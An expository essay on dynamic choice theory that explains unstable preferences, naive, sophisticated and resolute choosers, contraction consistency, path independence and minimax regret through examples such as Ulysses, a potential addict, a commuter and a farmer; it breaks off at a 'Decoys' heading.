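# Unstable preferences and how following them step by step can lead to a worse outcome

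## Preferences, menus and decision trees

An agent has unstable preferences when it ranks the same two options one way at one moment and the opposite way at another, although neither option has changed. This switch is called a preference reversal. It may occur after other options have disappeared, time has passed, or a coin has landed. If such an agent chooses what it prefers at each step, it can end up with something worse than an option it gave up earlier.

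The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an everyday example. A worker plans to save for a decent retirement, but as each chance to put money aside comes near, she prefers one more small indulgence first. No single indulgence ruins her, but together they can leave her without the savings she had planned on.

Philosophers, economists and psychologists study cases like hers under the name "dynamic choice". Their arguments use a few tools from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. An "agent" in that theory is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.

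### Preference orderings

An option is something the agent can choose, identified by the outcome it leads to. The basic comparison is weak preference, in which the agent ranks option A at least as high as option B. If it also ranks B at least as high as A, it is indifferent between them. Otherwise, it strictly prefers A.

Two conditions turn these pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. An agent that meets both conditions can list its options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and this list is its preference ordering.

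Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people live to sixty. Many people have no view on which is better, which is different from being indifferent. The encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice illustrates the difference with Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. If she were indifferent, adding a seventh day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday, but it doesn't.

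How much this matters depends on what a preference is. Some economists hold that preferences merely represent choices, which makes them automatically complete, since an agent facing two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and an agent may have no such judgment about some pairs of options. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill these gaps without violating the other conditions.

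Transitivity fails when preferences run in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jay, who is choosing among three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is middling on both counts, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B because the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more stimulating work, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But the pay gap between A and C is big enough to matter, so he prefers C to A. He cannot rank the jobs, because whichever one he puts first, he prefers another to it. The philosopher John Broome holds that judgments about which option is better cannot be circular in this way, since transitivity is part of what "better" means. Larry Temkin and others think that different features may properly stand out in different comparisons.

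Jay's circular preferences are stable, since he has the same ones on Monday and Friday. Intransitivity is therefore a separate problem from instability, though both can lead an agent to a worse outcome. An agent with unstable preferences may have a complete and transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes over time.

### Menus

A menu is the set of options open to the agent at a given moment. The standard assumption is that the agent has a single ordering over every option it could ever face, and that it chooses the highest-ranked option on any menu. On this assumption, the menu doesn't affect how the agent ranks the options.

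This assumption allows almost any tastes. Classical utilitarians expected consumers to maximise one specific utility function, as *Rationality in Economics* recounts, whereas the later theorists of revealed preference required a preference ordering but put hardly any restriction on it. In 1967 Sydney Afriat devised a test of whether a consumer's purchases at different prices and levels of wealth fit any such ordering. Purchases can fail the test because each combination of prices and wealth is in effect a different menu.

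The standard assumption implies contraction consistency, the rule that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Suppose a restaurant offers fish, steak and risotto, and a diner orders the fish. If the waiter then tells her that the risotto is no longer available and she switches to the steak, she breaks the rule.

If fish ranked highest among the three dishes, it also ranks highest on the shorter menu, because every dish there was on the longer one. A diner with a single strict ordering would therefore have chosen fish again. Because she switched, no such ordering can explain both of her choices.

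The rule needs two qualifications. First, if she is indifferent between fish and steak, she can order either without inconsistency, so the rule has to apply to the dishes she finds acceptable rather than to the one she happens to order. Let $C(M)$ be the set of acceptable options on menu $M$. Contraction consistency then requires that if $x$ is in $C(M)$, and $N$ is a menu made by removing options from $M$ that still contains $x$, then $x$ is in $C(N)$. Second, the fish must be the same option both times. If the missing risotto makes her suspect that the kitchen had a bad delivery, she is now comparing a riskier fish with the steak, so she has not reversed her preference.

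An agent making a series of choices eliminates some outcomes at each step, so its menu keeps shrinking. The rule applies to every menu it faces.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each choice or chance event is shown as a node. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that, by convention, a square marks a node where the agent chooses and a circle marks one where a chance event occurs.

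The standard illustration is Ulysses, who wants to sail home to Ithaca past an island where sirens sing so sweetly that he expects to stop there for good if he hears them. His tree has two choice nodes and three outcomes:

- At node 1, before sailing, Ulysses either has his crew tie him to the mast or sails unrestrained.
  - Tied to the mast, he reaches Ithaca with some humiliation, and the branch ends.
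  - Unrestrained, he comes to node 2, within earshot of the sirens, and chooses again.
    - He sails on and reaches Ithaca without humiliation.
    - He stops, and stays on the island indefinitely.

Before he sails, Ulysses prefers getting home untied to getting home tied up, and prefers either to staying on the island. If he could choose one of these three outcomes from a menu, he would choose to get home untied.

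In the tree, he cannot choose among the final outcomes directly. At node 1 he can pick the rope or no rope, and picking no rope leads to a second menu at node 2. Getting home freely therefore takes two choices, and he makes the second one later, with whatever ranking he has by then. If he still had the ranking he had on the quay, he would leave the rope, sail on, and finish where the single choice would have put him. But the song will change his ranking, so choosing an outcome once and choosing in steps lead him to different outcomes.

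A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach. Ulysses has three plans in principle, one for each outcome. In a tree with chance nodes, a plan also needs "if" clauses, such as "if the wind drops, turn back; if it holds, sail on".

### Gambles and expected utility

Once a tree contains chance nodes, the agent has to rank gambles as well as sure outcomes. The orthodox account of how it should do so is expected utility theory. A gamble $L$ leads to outcomes $O_1, O_2, \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and its expected utility is the sum over outcomes of probability times utility:

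$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(O_i)$$

The agent should prefer the gamble with the higher sum.

The numbers $u(O_i)$ must carry more information than a ranking of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. One gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, the top one could just as well be numbered 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better even though the agent's ranking of the outcomes hadn't changed.

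Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got the extra information from the agent's own preferences between gambles. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can find Bangkok's place between the other two by varying the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The end points are arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4), but her preferences fix the proportions.

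Ulysses can make the same calculation. Suppose the free voyage home has a utility of 1, the voyage tied to the mast 0.9, and staying on the island 0. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that a strong wind drowns out the singing, and that he will stay on the island if he hears it. Sailing unrestrained then has an expected utility of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = 0.25, which is less than 0.9, so he should ask to be tied to the mast.

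Utilities are derived from preferences, but only from preferences that obey certain axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used four: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage later proved a similar result for cases where the probabilities aren't given, deriving both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

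Expected utility theory therefore puts very few limits on what an agent can want. A miser and a saint can both maximise expected utility. The theory constrains how preferences fit together, and whether an agent ought to accept those constraints is a separate question. The four axioms, as stated, also do not cover time, so an agent could satisfy all of them on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday with another.

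### Greedy choice and three kinds of chooser

People use "greedy" for two different ways of moving through a decision tree. The first is to take the largest immediate payoff at each step and ignore what comes after. The second is to head for the outcome one now ranks highest, however distant, without asking whether one will still want it on the way there. A young man who gives up his evenings to train for a career he will drop within two years is greedy only in the second sense.

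Writers on the subject often say "myopic" where others say "greedy", and the two words are equally ambiguous. *Myopic Separability* points out that in the economic literature on changing tastes, a myopic consumer plans both present and future consumption by his current preferences and ignores the possibility that his preferences will differ next period. He may plan his consumption decades ahead and still be myopic in this sense. From here on, "greedy choice" means heading for the outcome one currently ranks highest.

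At each node of a decision tree, a naive chooser pursues the outcome it ranks highest at the time, without considering whether it will still want that outcome later. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best outcome it can reach given those choices. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it even when its later preferences favour abandoning it.

The naive and the sophisticated chooser disagree about which plans are available. A naive Ulysses counts all three of his plans as available, chooses sailing home untied, and sets off without having himself bound. A sophisticated Ulysses rules out that plan because he knows he won't carry it through, so he has himself tied up. Resolute choice fits this story badly because the song changes what Ulysses cares about. Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind agents whose preferences between gambles violate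 Independence.

The three types entered the literature between 1955 and 1990. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time, and concluded that he will generally depart later from the plan that is best today, even if everything turns out as he expected. Strotz called a consumer who doesn't notice this a "spendthrift". A consumer who does notice can bind himself in advance, which is precommitment, or choose the best plan he will actually follow, which Strotz called "consistent planning". Peter Hammond extended the problem beyond consumer theory in 1976. According to Lotito, he set aside why tastes change, reduced the problem to the fact that preferences reverse, and illustrated it with a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He also gave consistent planning its present name, sophisticated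 choice. Edward McClennen credited Strotz with the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice, and in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) he set out resolute choice as an alternative to both.

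## How choosing by present preference leads to a worse outcome

### The potential addict

Hammond's 1976 example, the person deciding whether to try an addictive drug, is like the voyage of Ulysses without the rope. She has two choices to make, and they lead to one of three outcomes:

- At node 1 she either refuses the drug or takes it.
  - If she refuses, she never starts. This is outcome c, and the branch ends.
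  - If she takes it, she comes to node 2 and chooses again.
    - She stops while the drug is still harmless, which is outcome a.
    - She carries on and becomes addicted, which is outcome b.

At node 1 she prefers the pleasure without the addiction (a) to having neither (c), and prefers having neither to having both (b). By node 2 the drug has changed her ranking, and she prefers b to a.

At node 1, a naive chooser prefers a of the three outcomes. She has to pass through node 2 to reach it, so she takes the drug. At node 2 only a and b remain, and she now prefers b, so she carries on. She ends with the outcome she ranked last at node 1, although at both nodes she pursued the one she most wanted at the time.

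In Lotito's account, the person is certain from the start that she will become addicted if she tries the drug. A naive chooser knows this but mistakenly plans as though she will still have her present ranking at node 2. A sophisticated chooser would use the same knowledge to settle for c, and a resolute one would take the drug and stop in time.

Suppose that, on her first ranking, a has a utility of 10, c has 6 and b has 0. She turned down a sure 6 to try for 10 and got 0. These figures measure her loss but don't affect her choices. She would take the same path if c had a utility of 1 or 9, because this tree contains no chance events.

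The figures matter when the drug might not change her ranking. Let $q$ be the chance that it does. By her first ranking, taking the drug has an expected utility of $10(1-q)$, which is more than 6 when $q$ is below 0.4. If $q$ is 0.1, the expected utility is 9, so taking the drug was a reasonable choice even if she becomes addicted. But a naive chooser treats $q$ as zero whatever its true value, so she also takes the drug when $q$ is 0.9 and the expected utility is only 1.

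Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, similarly distinguishes bad luck from error. The consequences he calls predictably regrettable come from mistakes the agent should have recognised beforehand, not from bad luck in a gamble that it was rational to take.

### From a reversal to an abandoned plan

The same thing can happen with any options. Suppose an agent would choose $x$ from a menu $M$, but when it faces a smaller menu $N$ that still contains $x$, it chooses $y$ and no longer finds $x$ acceptable. Then there is a decision tree in which a naive chooser with these preferences abandons its plan.

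In the tree, node 1 has a separate branch for each option that is in $M$ but not in $N$, and each of these branches leads directly to that option and ends there. One more branch from node 1 leads to node 2, where the menu is $N$.

From node 1 the agent can reach everything in $M$, so it plans to get $x$. Since $x$ is in $N$, the agent has to go on to node 2 to get it, which rules out every option outside $N$. At node 2 it chooses $y$ from $N$, which completes the proof. In the potential addict's tree, $M$ contains a, b and c, $N$ contains a and b, $x$ is a, and $y$ is b.

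The construction works whatever causes the preference to reverse. When the risotto runs out, the diner switches from fish to steak because the menu has become shorter. The drug user would prefer b to a at node 2 even if c were still available, because the drug has changed her ranking. In a case like hers, node 2 has to come after that change.

Whether an agent that abandons its plan loses by having made it depends on what it gave up at node 1. The agent initially preferred $x$ to $y$, since it would have chosen $x$ from a menu containing both. But if it was never going to choose $x$ at node 2, ending with $y$ doesn't show that it should have chosen differently at node 1. If some option $z$ was available only at node 1, and the agent initially ranked $z$ between $x$ and $y$, then it passed up $z$ for the sake of $x$ and ended with $y$, which it had ranked below $z$.

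If there is no such $z$, going on does no harm. Suppose the drug user had first ranked a over b over c, because she thought even addiction was better than never trying the drug. She would still plan to stop and then fail to. But taking the drug would get her b, while refusing it would get her c, so by her first ranking she would be right to take it.

### One fixed ordering does no harm

An agent with a single, unchanging ordering can choose naively at every node and still get the best outcome in the tree. Let $x$ be the outcome it ranks highest among those it can reach from node 1. It takes a branch that leads to $x$, so at the next node it has fewer options but $x$ is still one of them. By contraction consistency, $x$ is still its choice. The same reasoning applies at each later node until the agent reaches $x$. If several outcomes tie for first place, it may switch between them, but it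 loses nothing by doing so.

This proof covers only decision trees without chance nodes, because an agent that faces gambles needs more than a preference ordering to be safe. In such trees, an agent with a fixed ordering will choose later as it would choose now, so predicting its later choices cannot improve its plan.

Economists study a related property called path independence. Plott (1973) gave several sets of axioms for it, covering choices from finite menus, and Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) trace the underlying idea to Kenneth Arrow's book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Instead of choosing from a whole menu at once, the agent splits it into two batches, $A$ and $B$, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. Its choices are path independent if the result is always the same as it would have been from the whole menu:

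$$C(A \cup B) = C\big(C(A) \cup C(B)\big)$$

With a fixed ordering, choosing the best option from each batch and then comparing the winners always selects the highest-ranked option on the whole menu. That option must be in one of the batches, so it wins there and then wins the final comparison. In the same way, if the better player won every match in a knockout tournament, the best player would win the tournament whatever the draw.

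Jay prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. He compares two of the jobs first and then compares the winner with the third. If he starts with A and B, he keeps A and then gives it up for C. If he starts with B and C, he ends up with A, and if he starts with A and C, he ends up with B. He always takes the job he sees last, so a recruiter who controls the order of the offers can decide which job he takes.

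Yokote and colleagues warn of a similar problem when firms review contracts. If a firm's choices aren't path independent, the contracts it ends up with can depend on the order in which it reviews them. The firm may regret rejecting some offers, and whoever sets the order can favour particular candidates.

They also cite a 1981 theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski, which shows that path independence holds exactly when two conditions are both met. One is the substitutes condition, which in this setting amounts to contraction consistency. The other is that removing options the agent would have rejected anyway doesn't change its choice. The diner violates both, because she orders fish from the full menu but switches to steak when the risotto, which she would have rejected, is removed. If the waiter offers her fish and steak first and mentions the risotto only afterwards, she rejects the fish,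 even though she would have ordered it from the full menu.

### Worse by whose standard?

So far, "worse" has meant worse by the agent's first ordering. But the agent has a different ordering at node 2, and it isn't obvious why the first one should decide whether things have gone badly. Lotito gives the drug user's ranking at node 2 for only a and b, because c is no longer available there. The argument depends heavily on how she would rank c at that point.

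Suppose first that her later ranking is b, a, c. She likes her new life and is glad she didn't refuse the drug. The result is worse than c by her earlier ranking but better than c by her later one, so it is a loss only if the earlier ranking takes priority.

It isn't clear that the drug user's preferences before and after are enough to show that she was harmed. Imagine someone who finds jazz tedious but agrees to go to concerts with a friend for one season. She would rather stay at home than become someone who spends every weekend at jazz clubs. By the end of the season she loves the music, and she keeps going for the rest of her life, grateful that she went. If a is one season of concerts, b is a lifetime of them and c is staying at home, her rankings before and after match the drug user's exactly. Few people would say that she was harmed. If the drug user was, the reason must be something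 about addiction that the tree and the two orderings leave out, such as damage to her health or to her ability to judge her own life.

Now suppose that the later ranking is c, b, a. The drug user wishes she had never started, but she now finds stopping harder to bear than carrying on, so she still chooses b over a at node 2. This time both her earlier and later selves rank c over b, so she has ended up with something worse than the option she turned down. This is true even though the two selves disagree about a, which the earlier self ranks first and the later self ranks last.

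In the third possibility, b, c, a, the later self has what she ranks highest, as in the first case. Her two selves therefore agree that she has lost out only if she comes to rank c above both of the options she still has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases its standard on the agent's lasting concerns instead of on either ranking. The woman who fails to save for retirement wants a decent retirement throughout, and her spending serves that concern badly. The encyclopedia grants that someone might change so deeply that no such concerns remain, in which case inconsistent choices may be unavoidable, but it sets such people aside. The standard works well for the woman who fails to save, but it applies to the contented drug user only if she still cares about something that the addiction is damaging.

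Another possible standard, which Hammond quotes from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, is the agent's own judgement after seeing an analysis of her choices. A way of behaving is irrational for her if she would then want to have chosen differently or to choose differently in future. By this test, the drug user who wishes that she had never started was irrational. Whether the contented user was irrational depends on when she sees the analysis. At node 2 she would not want to change anything, but at node 1 she would see that she is heading for the outcome she ranks last and would want to change course. The test therefore doesn't settle which of her selves is right.

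The test works better when a person holds both rankings at nearly the same time. In an example Hammond takes from Leonard Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small next to the price of the car. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he certainly wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio, and he concludes that he was making an error. His circumstances and tastes haven't changed. No outsider has to choose between his two judgments, because on reflection he trusts one more than the other.

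Hammond's theory defines regret by outcomes. For every menu, a regret function picks out the outcomes the agent should avoid, but never all of them. Applying this function to pairs of outcomes gives a ranking. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid predictable regret in every finite decision tree only if this ranking is complete and transitive. In trees with chance events, the ranking must also satisfy Independence and a related condition. So by his standard, the fixed ordering that was enough to protect the naive chooser is also necessary.

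Two features of the theory limit what this result can show about unstable preferences. First, its definitions make preferences complete, because at least one outcome in every pair must be free of regret and Hammond counts the agent as weakly preferring that one. Second, the ranking isn't tied to a particular time. The theory can therefore identify an agent's mistakes when their values stay the same, but it doesn't determine which ranking to use when those values change.

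In *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, Jaffray (1999) notes that a decision-maker at a given node can affect only what comes after it, and he finds it far from obvious that she should care about anything else. But he thinks that all of a person's selves together should reject a plan if another available plan gives a better result whatever happens. He calls this requirement, strict dominance, undisputed. If the naive chooser can be shown to violate it, the argument against naive choice no longer depends on whether the earlier or the later self has authority.

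### An improved copy

A suitable option at node 1 would rank above the agent's final outcome in every preference ordering the agent ever has. The simplest way to make one is to copy that outcome and improve it slightly.

A commuter might prefer each morning to cycle home that evening, but prefer each evening to take a taxi. The taxi costs £20 in the evening, or £12 if she commits to it in the morning. In the morning she ranks cycling first, then the £12 taxi, then the £20 taxi. By evening she ranks the £12 taxi first, then the £20 taxi, then cycling.

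A naive chooser doesn't book the £12 taxi, because she plans to cycle. In the evening she prefers a taxi and pays £20 for one. Both of her rankings put the £12 taxi above the £20 taxi, so by either one she is £8 worse off than if she had booked, whether or not cycling is really better for her.

The same method works for any two options whose ranking an agent later reverses. Suppose it first ranks $x$ over $y$ and later ranks $y$ over $x$. Let $y^+$ be $y$ with a small benefit added, available only at node 1. If the agent still ranks $x$ above $y^+$ at first, it will pass up $y^+$, head for $x$, and end with $y$. This condition limits the size of the benefit, and therefore the size of the loss. If the commuter would give up cycling in the morning for a taxi at £5 or less, she will turn down any advance price above £5, and she can lose almost £15.

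Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that a person's actions don't reveal a plan she abandoned, because she never carried it out. Someone who tries a drug and becomes addicted might have planned to stop, or might have preferred addiction all along. Economists therefore often look for what Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called "smoking guns", such as a person giving something up to restrict her own later choices. A naive chooser doesn't do this, because she sees no need to.

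The commuter's £20 fare is stronger evidence that her preferences changed, because someone with fixed preferences who prefers paying less would not choose to turn down £12 and then pay £20 for the same ride. But it doesn't prove that they changed. She may have had good reason to expect to cycle and then found that her bicycle had a puncture.

The improved copy causes a difficulty when preferences depend on the menu. Suppose the diner can order risotto at once or go on to a second menu of fish and steak. She plans on fish while all three dishes are available, but orders steak once she can no longer have risotto. To make her lose by every standard, the restaurant adds steak with a free glass of wine to the first menu. The argument then requires her to pass up this offer because she still plans on fish, even though the menu has changed.

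But she can now choose from four dishes, and her choice from three doesn't determine what she would choose from four. Next to a plain steak at the same price, the steak with wine may look like such a bargain that she orders it immediately. In that case she loses nothing, because the offer meant to expose her inconsistent preferences has changed them.

The commuter's case doesn't have this problem. Her ranking changes with the time of day, and the £12 offer has no effect on how she compares cycling with a £20 taxi. For agents like her, a reversal guarantees that someone could design a tree with a sure loss. For an agent with menu-dependent preferences, the proof must also assume that the agent still chooses $x$ after $y^+$ is added to the menu, which has to be checked for each case. More basically, the proof assumes that the agent counts everything it can eventually reach as part of its present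 menu. If the diner at the first stage thinks only about whether to order risotto or wait, her choice from the three dishes doesn't predict what she will do.

An agent can also end up with a worse version of an outcome they could have had at the start, even if their preferences never reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving Isaac, just as Kay could not rank her holiday against her painting course. Abraham may therefore reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he still cannot rank the two options, so he may reasonably turn back. But turning back is definitely worse than never having set out, because by then he has badly damaged his son's trust.

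Abraham never ranks the same two options in opposite ways, and he satisfies contraction consistency, since sacrificing Isaac is acceptable to him both at home and at the mountain. Turning back becomes acceptable only once he can no longer stay at home, which is better than turning back in every respect that matters to him. A complete ordering rules this out. If staying at home and sacrificing Isaac had been equally good, turning back would have been worse than both, and he would have gone through with the sacrifice. Unlike the commuter, whose preferences lead her to the loss, Abraham could have avoided it without acting against any preference, either by staying at home or by going through with the sacrifice.

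### What the argument depends on

For preferences that do reverse, the argument has four requirements.

**A reversal between options that are still open.** If the drug user's ranking changed from a, c, b to a, b, c, she would stop as planned, because she still ranks a first and c is gone by node 2. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find a similar result for a consumer who spreads the consumption of a single good over time. They give conditions under which her tastes change but she would make the same plan whether she was naive or sophisticated, and would never revise it. Her behaviour then looks exactly like that of someone with constant tastes. Unstable preferences can therefore be harmless, depending on which options the change affects and when.

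**An irrevocable loss of options.** If the commuter could still get the £12 fare in the evening, she would take it and lose nothing by not having booked. If the drug user could return to c at node 2, she would do so if her later ranking were c, b, a. If it were b, a, c, she would stay where she was, which would be a loss only by her first ranking.

**No foresight.** A commuter who knows in the morning that she will take a taxi in the evening books the cheaper one.

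If an agent has two orderings, an outcome counts as worse if both rank it below an option the agent rejected. It is harder to establish that an outcome is worse when the agent has no ordering at all. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He prefers the money at every step, so after 1,000 weeks he has $10 million but is in excruciating pain and would rather have stayed at 0.

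Like Jay's, his preferences are stable but circular. He prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, but he also prefers setting 1 to setting 0, since at setting 1 he would have been $10,000 richer and felt no different. Wherever he stops, he prefers some other setting. His preferences between pairs of settings therefore can't explain why ending at 1,000 is a disaster and ending at 0 is not. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou responds that rational choice must also take into account how an agent appraises each outcome, for instance as acceptable or unacceptable, and that the agent's preferences don't fully capture these appraisals.

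## Preferences that depend on which options remain

An agent's ranking can reverse when an option it was never going to choose is removed, even though its tastes stay the same. The diner switched from fish to steak for no stated reason, but at least one respectable decision rule requires switches of this kind.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a decision rule for agents that have no probabilities. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit it to Niehans and Savage and use an example to show why someone might want it. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. The fall has broken one cupcake if the stairs are ten feet high, or ten cupcakes if they are fifteen feet high. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten.

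The robot can carry on, which is worth 10,000 if one cupcake is broken and −10,000 if ten are. It can go back for a fresh batch, which is worth 0. Or it can open the box and count before deciding, which uses up 4,999 and leaves it with 5,001 or −4,999. The best choice depends on how likely each height is, and the robot has no evidence about that. If it thinks the two heights equally likely, counting has the highest expected utility. If it gives the lower stairs a 51% chance, it should carry on, and if it gives the higher stairs a 51% chance, it should go back.

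Minimax regret does without the figure. For each act and each state of the world, the agent works out how far the act's payoff falls short of the best payoff any act on the menu would have given in that state. This shortfall is the act's regret. It is a difference between two payoffs, and the agent need not feel anything. For an act $f$, a state $s$ and a menu $M$, it is

$$reg_M(f,s) = \max_{g \in M} u(g(s)) - u(f(s))$$

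The agent then picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. The robot's largest regret is 10,000 if it carries on, 10,000 if it goes back, and 4,999 if it counts, so it chooses to count.

The problem arises because the formula depends on the menu $M$. Suppose a farmer has no idea whether the summer will be dry or wet. She can plant maize, sorghum or rice.

| Crop | Payoff if dry | Payoff if wet | Largest regret with all three crops | Largest regret without rice |
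|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Sorghum | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Rice | 0 | 12 | 8 | – |

With all three crops available, the best payoff is 8 in a dry summer and 12 in a wet one. Maize falls short of the best by 5 in a dry summer and 6 in a wet one, sorghum by 0 and 10, and rice by 8 and 0. The farmer plans to plant maize because its largest shortfall is the smallest of the three, so she lets this week's deadline for ordering rice seed pass. She can still buy maize or sorghum seed until planting time.

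At planting time she recalculates. With rice gone, the best payoff in a wet summer is 6, from maize. Maize still falls 5 short of the best payoff in a dry summer, but sorghum now falls only 4 short in a wet one, so she plants sorghum. She ends up with the crop she had first ranked last instead of rice, which she had ranked second. She has learned nothing about the weather since then. Her choice changed because removing rice cut sorghum's largest regret by 6 and maize's by only 1.

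Whether her first calculation should be the standard hardly matters here, because rice ranks above sorghum, the crop she planted, on both menus that contain the two. If she had only rice and sorghum to choose from, their largest regrets would be 8 and 10, so she would choose rice. The result for maize is even odder, because she chooses it only when both other crops are available. Compared with sorghum alone, maize has the larger maximum regret, 5 to 4, and compared with rice alone it also has the larger, 6 to 3.

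She can also lose by the stricter test of the improved copy. Suppose that, for this week only, the shop also sells a better sorghum seed that yields 2 more in any weather, for payoffs of 10 and 4. The largest regrets are then 7 for maize, 8 for the better sorghum, and 10 for both rice and ordinary sorghum. Maize still has the smallest, so the added seed doesn't change her plan, whereas in the diner's case we couldn't tell whether the added dish would. She turns the better seed down and later plants ordinary sorghum, which leaves her 2 worse off in any weather than the better seed would have.

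The menu matters because the rule looks only at each act's worst case. If the farmer had a probability for each kind of summer and minimised her *expected* regret, the best available payoff would enter every crop's sum in the same way:

$$E[reg_M(f)] = E\Big[\max_{g \in M} u(g)\Big] - EU(f)$$

Removing rice would lower the first term by the same amount for maize and sorghum, so their order would not change. Minimising expected regret with a single set of probabilities therefore gives the same ranking as maximising expected utility.

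### Whether a lost option still counts

The farmer switched because, at planting time, she calculated regret using only maize and sorghum. If she had kept rice in the comparison, the largest regret would still have been 6 for maize and 10 for sorghum, and she would have planted maize as planned.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, distinguish between two menus. The agent chooses from one, which contains only the options still available, and measures regret against the other, which may also include options it has given up. Earlier work on regret in sequential decisions had mostly used the menu of available options for both purposes without discussing that choice.

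Their own example is about procrastination. A student has an exam in two days, which may be easy or hard. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. Studying on both days is worthwhile only if the exam is hard, and never studying hurts her only if it is hard. One set of payoffs that fits their conditions is 0 (easy) and 10 (hard) for studying on both days, 4 and 4 for playing and then studying, and 7 and 2 for playing on both days. The largest regrets are then 7, 6 and 8, so she plays today and intends to study tomorrow. The next day, if she compares only the two remaining options, studying has a largest regret of 3 and playing has one of 2, so she plays again. If she still includes studying on both days in the comparison, the largest regrets are 6 and 8, and she studies.

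In general, if the comparison menu never changes and the agent learns nothing new, each act keeps the same largest regret from the first node to the last. The ordering of acts therefore stays fixed, and the agent can choose naively without harm. Halpern and Leung prove this for a broader family of regret rules, in which the agent uses several probability estimates and trusts some more than others. They also show that naive choice can cause harm once the agent learns something along the way. In one of their examples, the student plans to study on the second day, but after finding out whether the exam is hard or easy, she prefers to play in either case.

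Many decision theorists would call it irrational to take rice into account once it is no longer available. On their view, the rational choice at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it, a principle known as separability. The economist Mark Machina described the procedure as snipping the tree at the present node and throwing the rest away. A second farmer next door might have the same soil and the same payoffs, but a shop that never stocked rice. At planting time, both farmers can choose maize or sorghum, and neither knows what the summer will bring. If the first farmer takes rice into account, she plants maize while her neighbour plants sorghum, even though their situations differ only in that her shop once stocked rice.

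The neighbour's case can also support the opposing view. She planned to plant sorghum from the start because it was the better of her two crops, while the first farmer planned to plant maize. If both ignore the past, they must make the same choice at planting time, so one of them must abandon her plan. Halpern and Leung use a similar pair of decision trees to show that an agent which minimises regret cannot rule out reversals unless it counts the options it has given up. Anyone who minimises regret therefore has to choose between separability and sticking to plans. Those who find separability obvious will take this as a reason to reject regret minimisation.

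People who count lost options also need to decide how long to count them. Halpern and Leung observe that someone considering a new job may compare it with where a career they gave up years ago might have led. They suggest that recently lost options could get more weight than old ones, with the regret measured against each option multiplied by its weight. But if the weights fade, the reversal can return. If rice has weight $w$ by planting time, maize's largest regret is 5 or $6w$, whichever is greater, and sorghum's is 4 or $10w$. Once $w$ falls below one half, the farmer plants sorghum again.

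### Decoys

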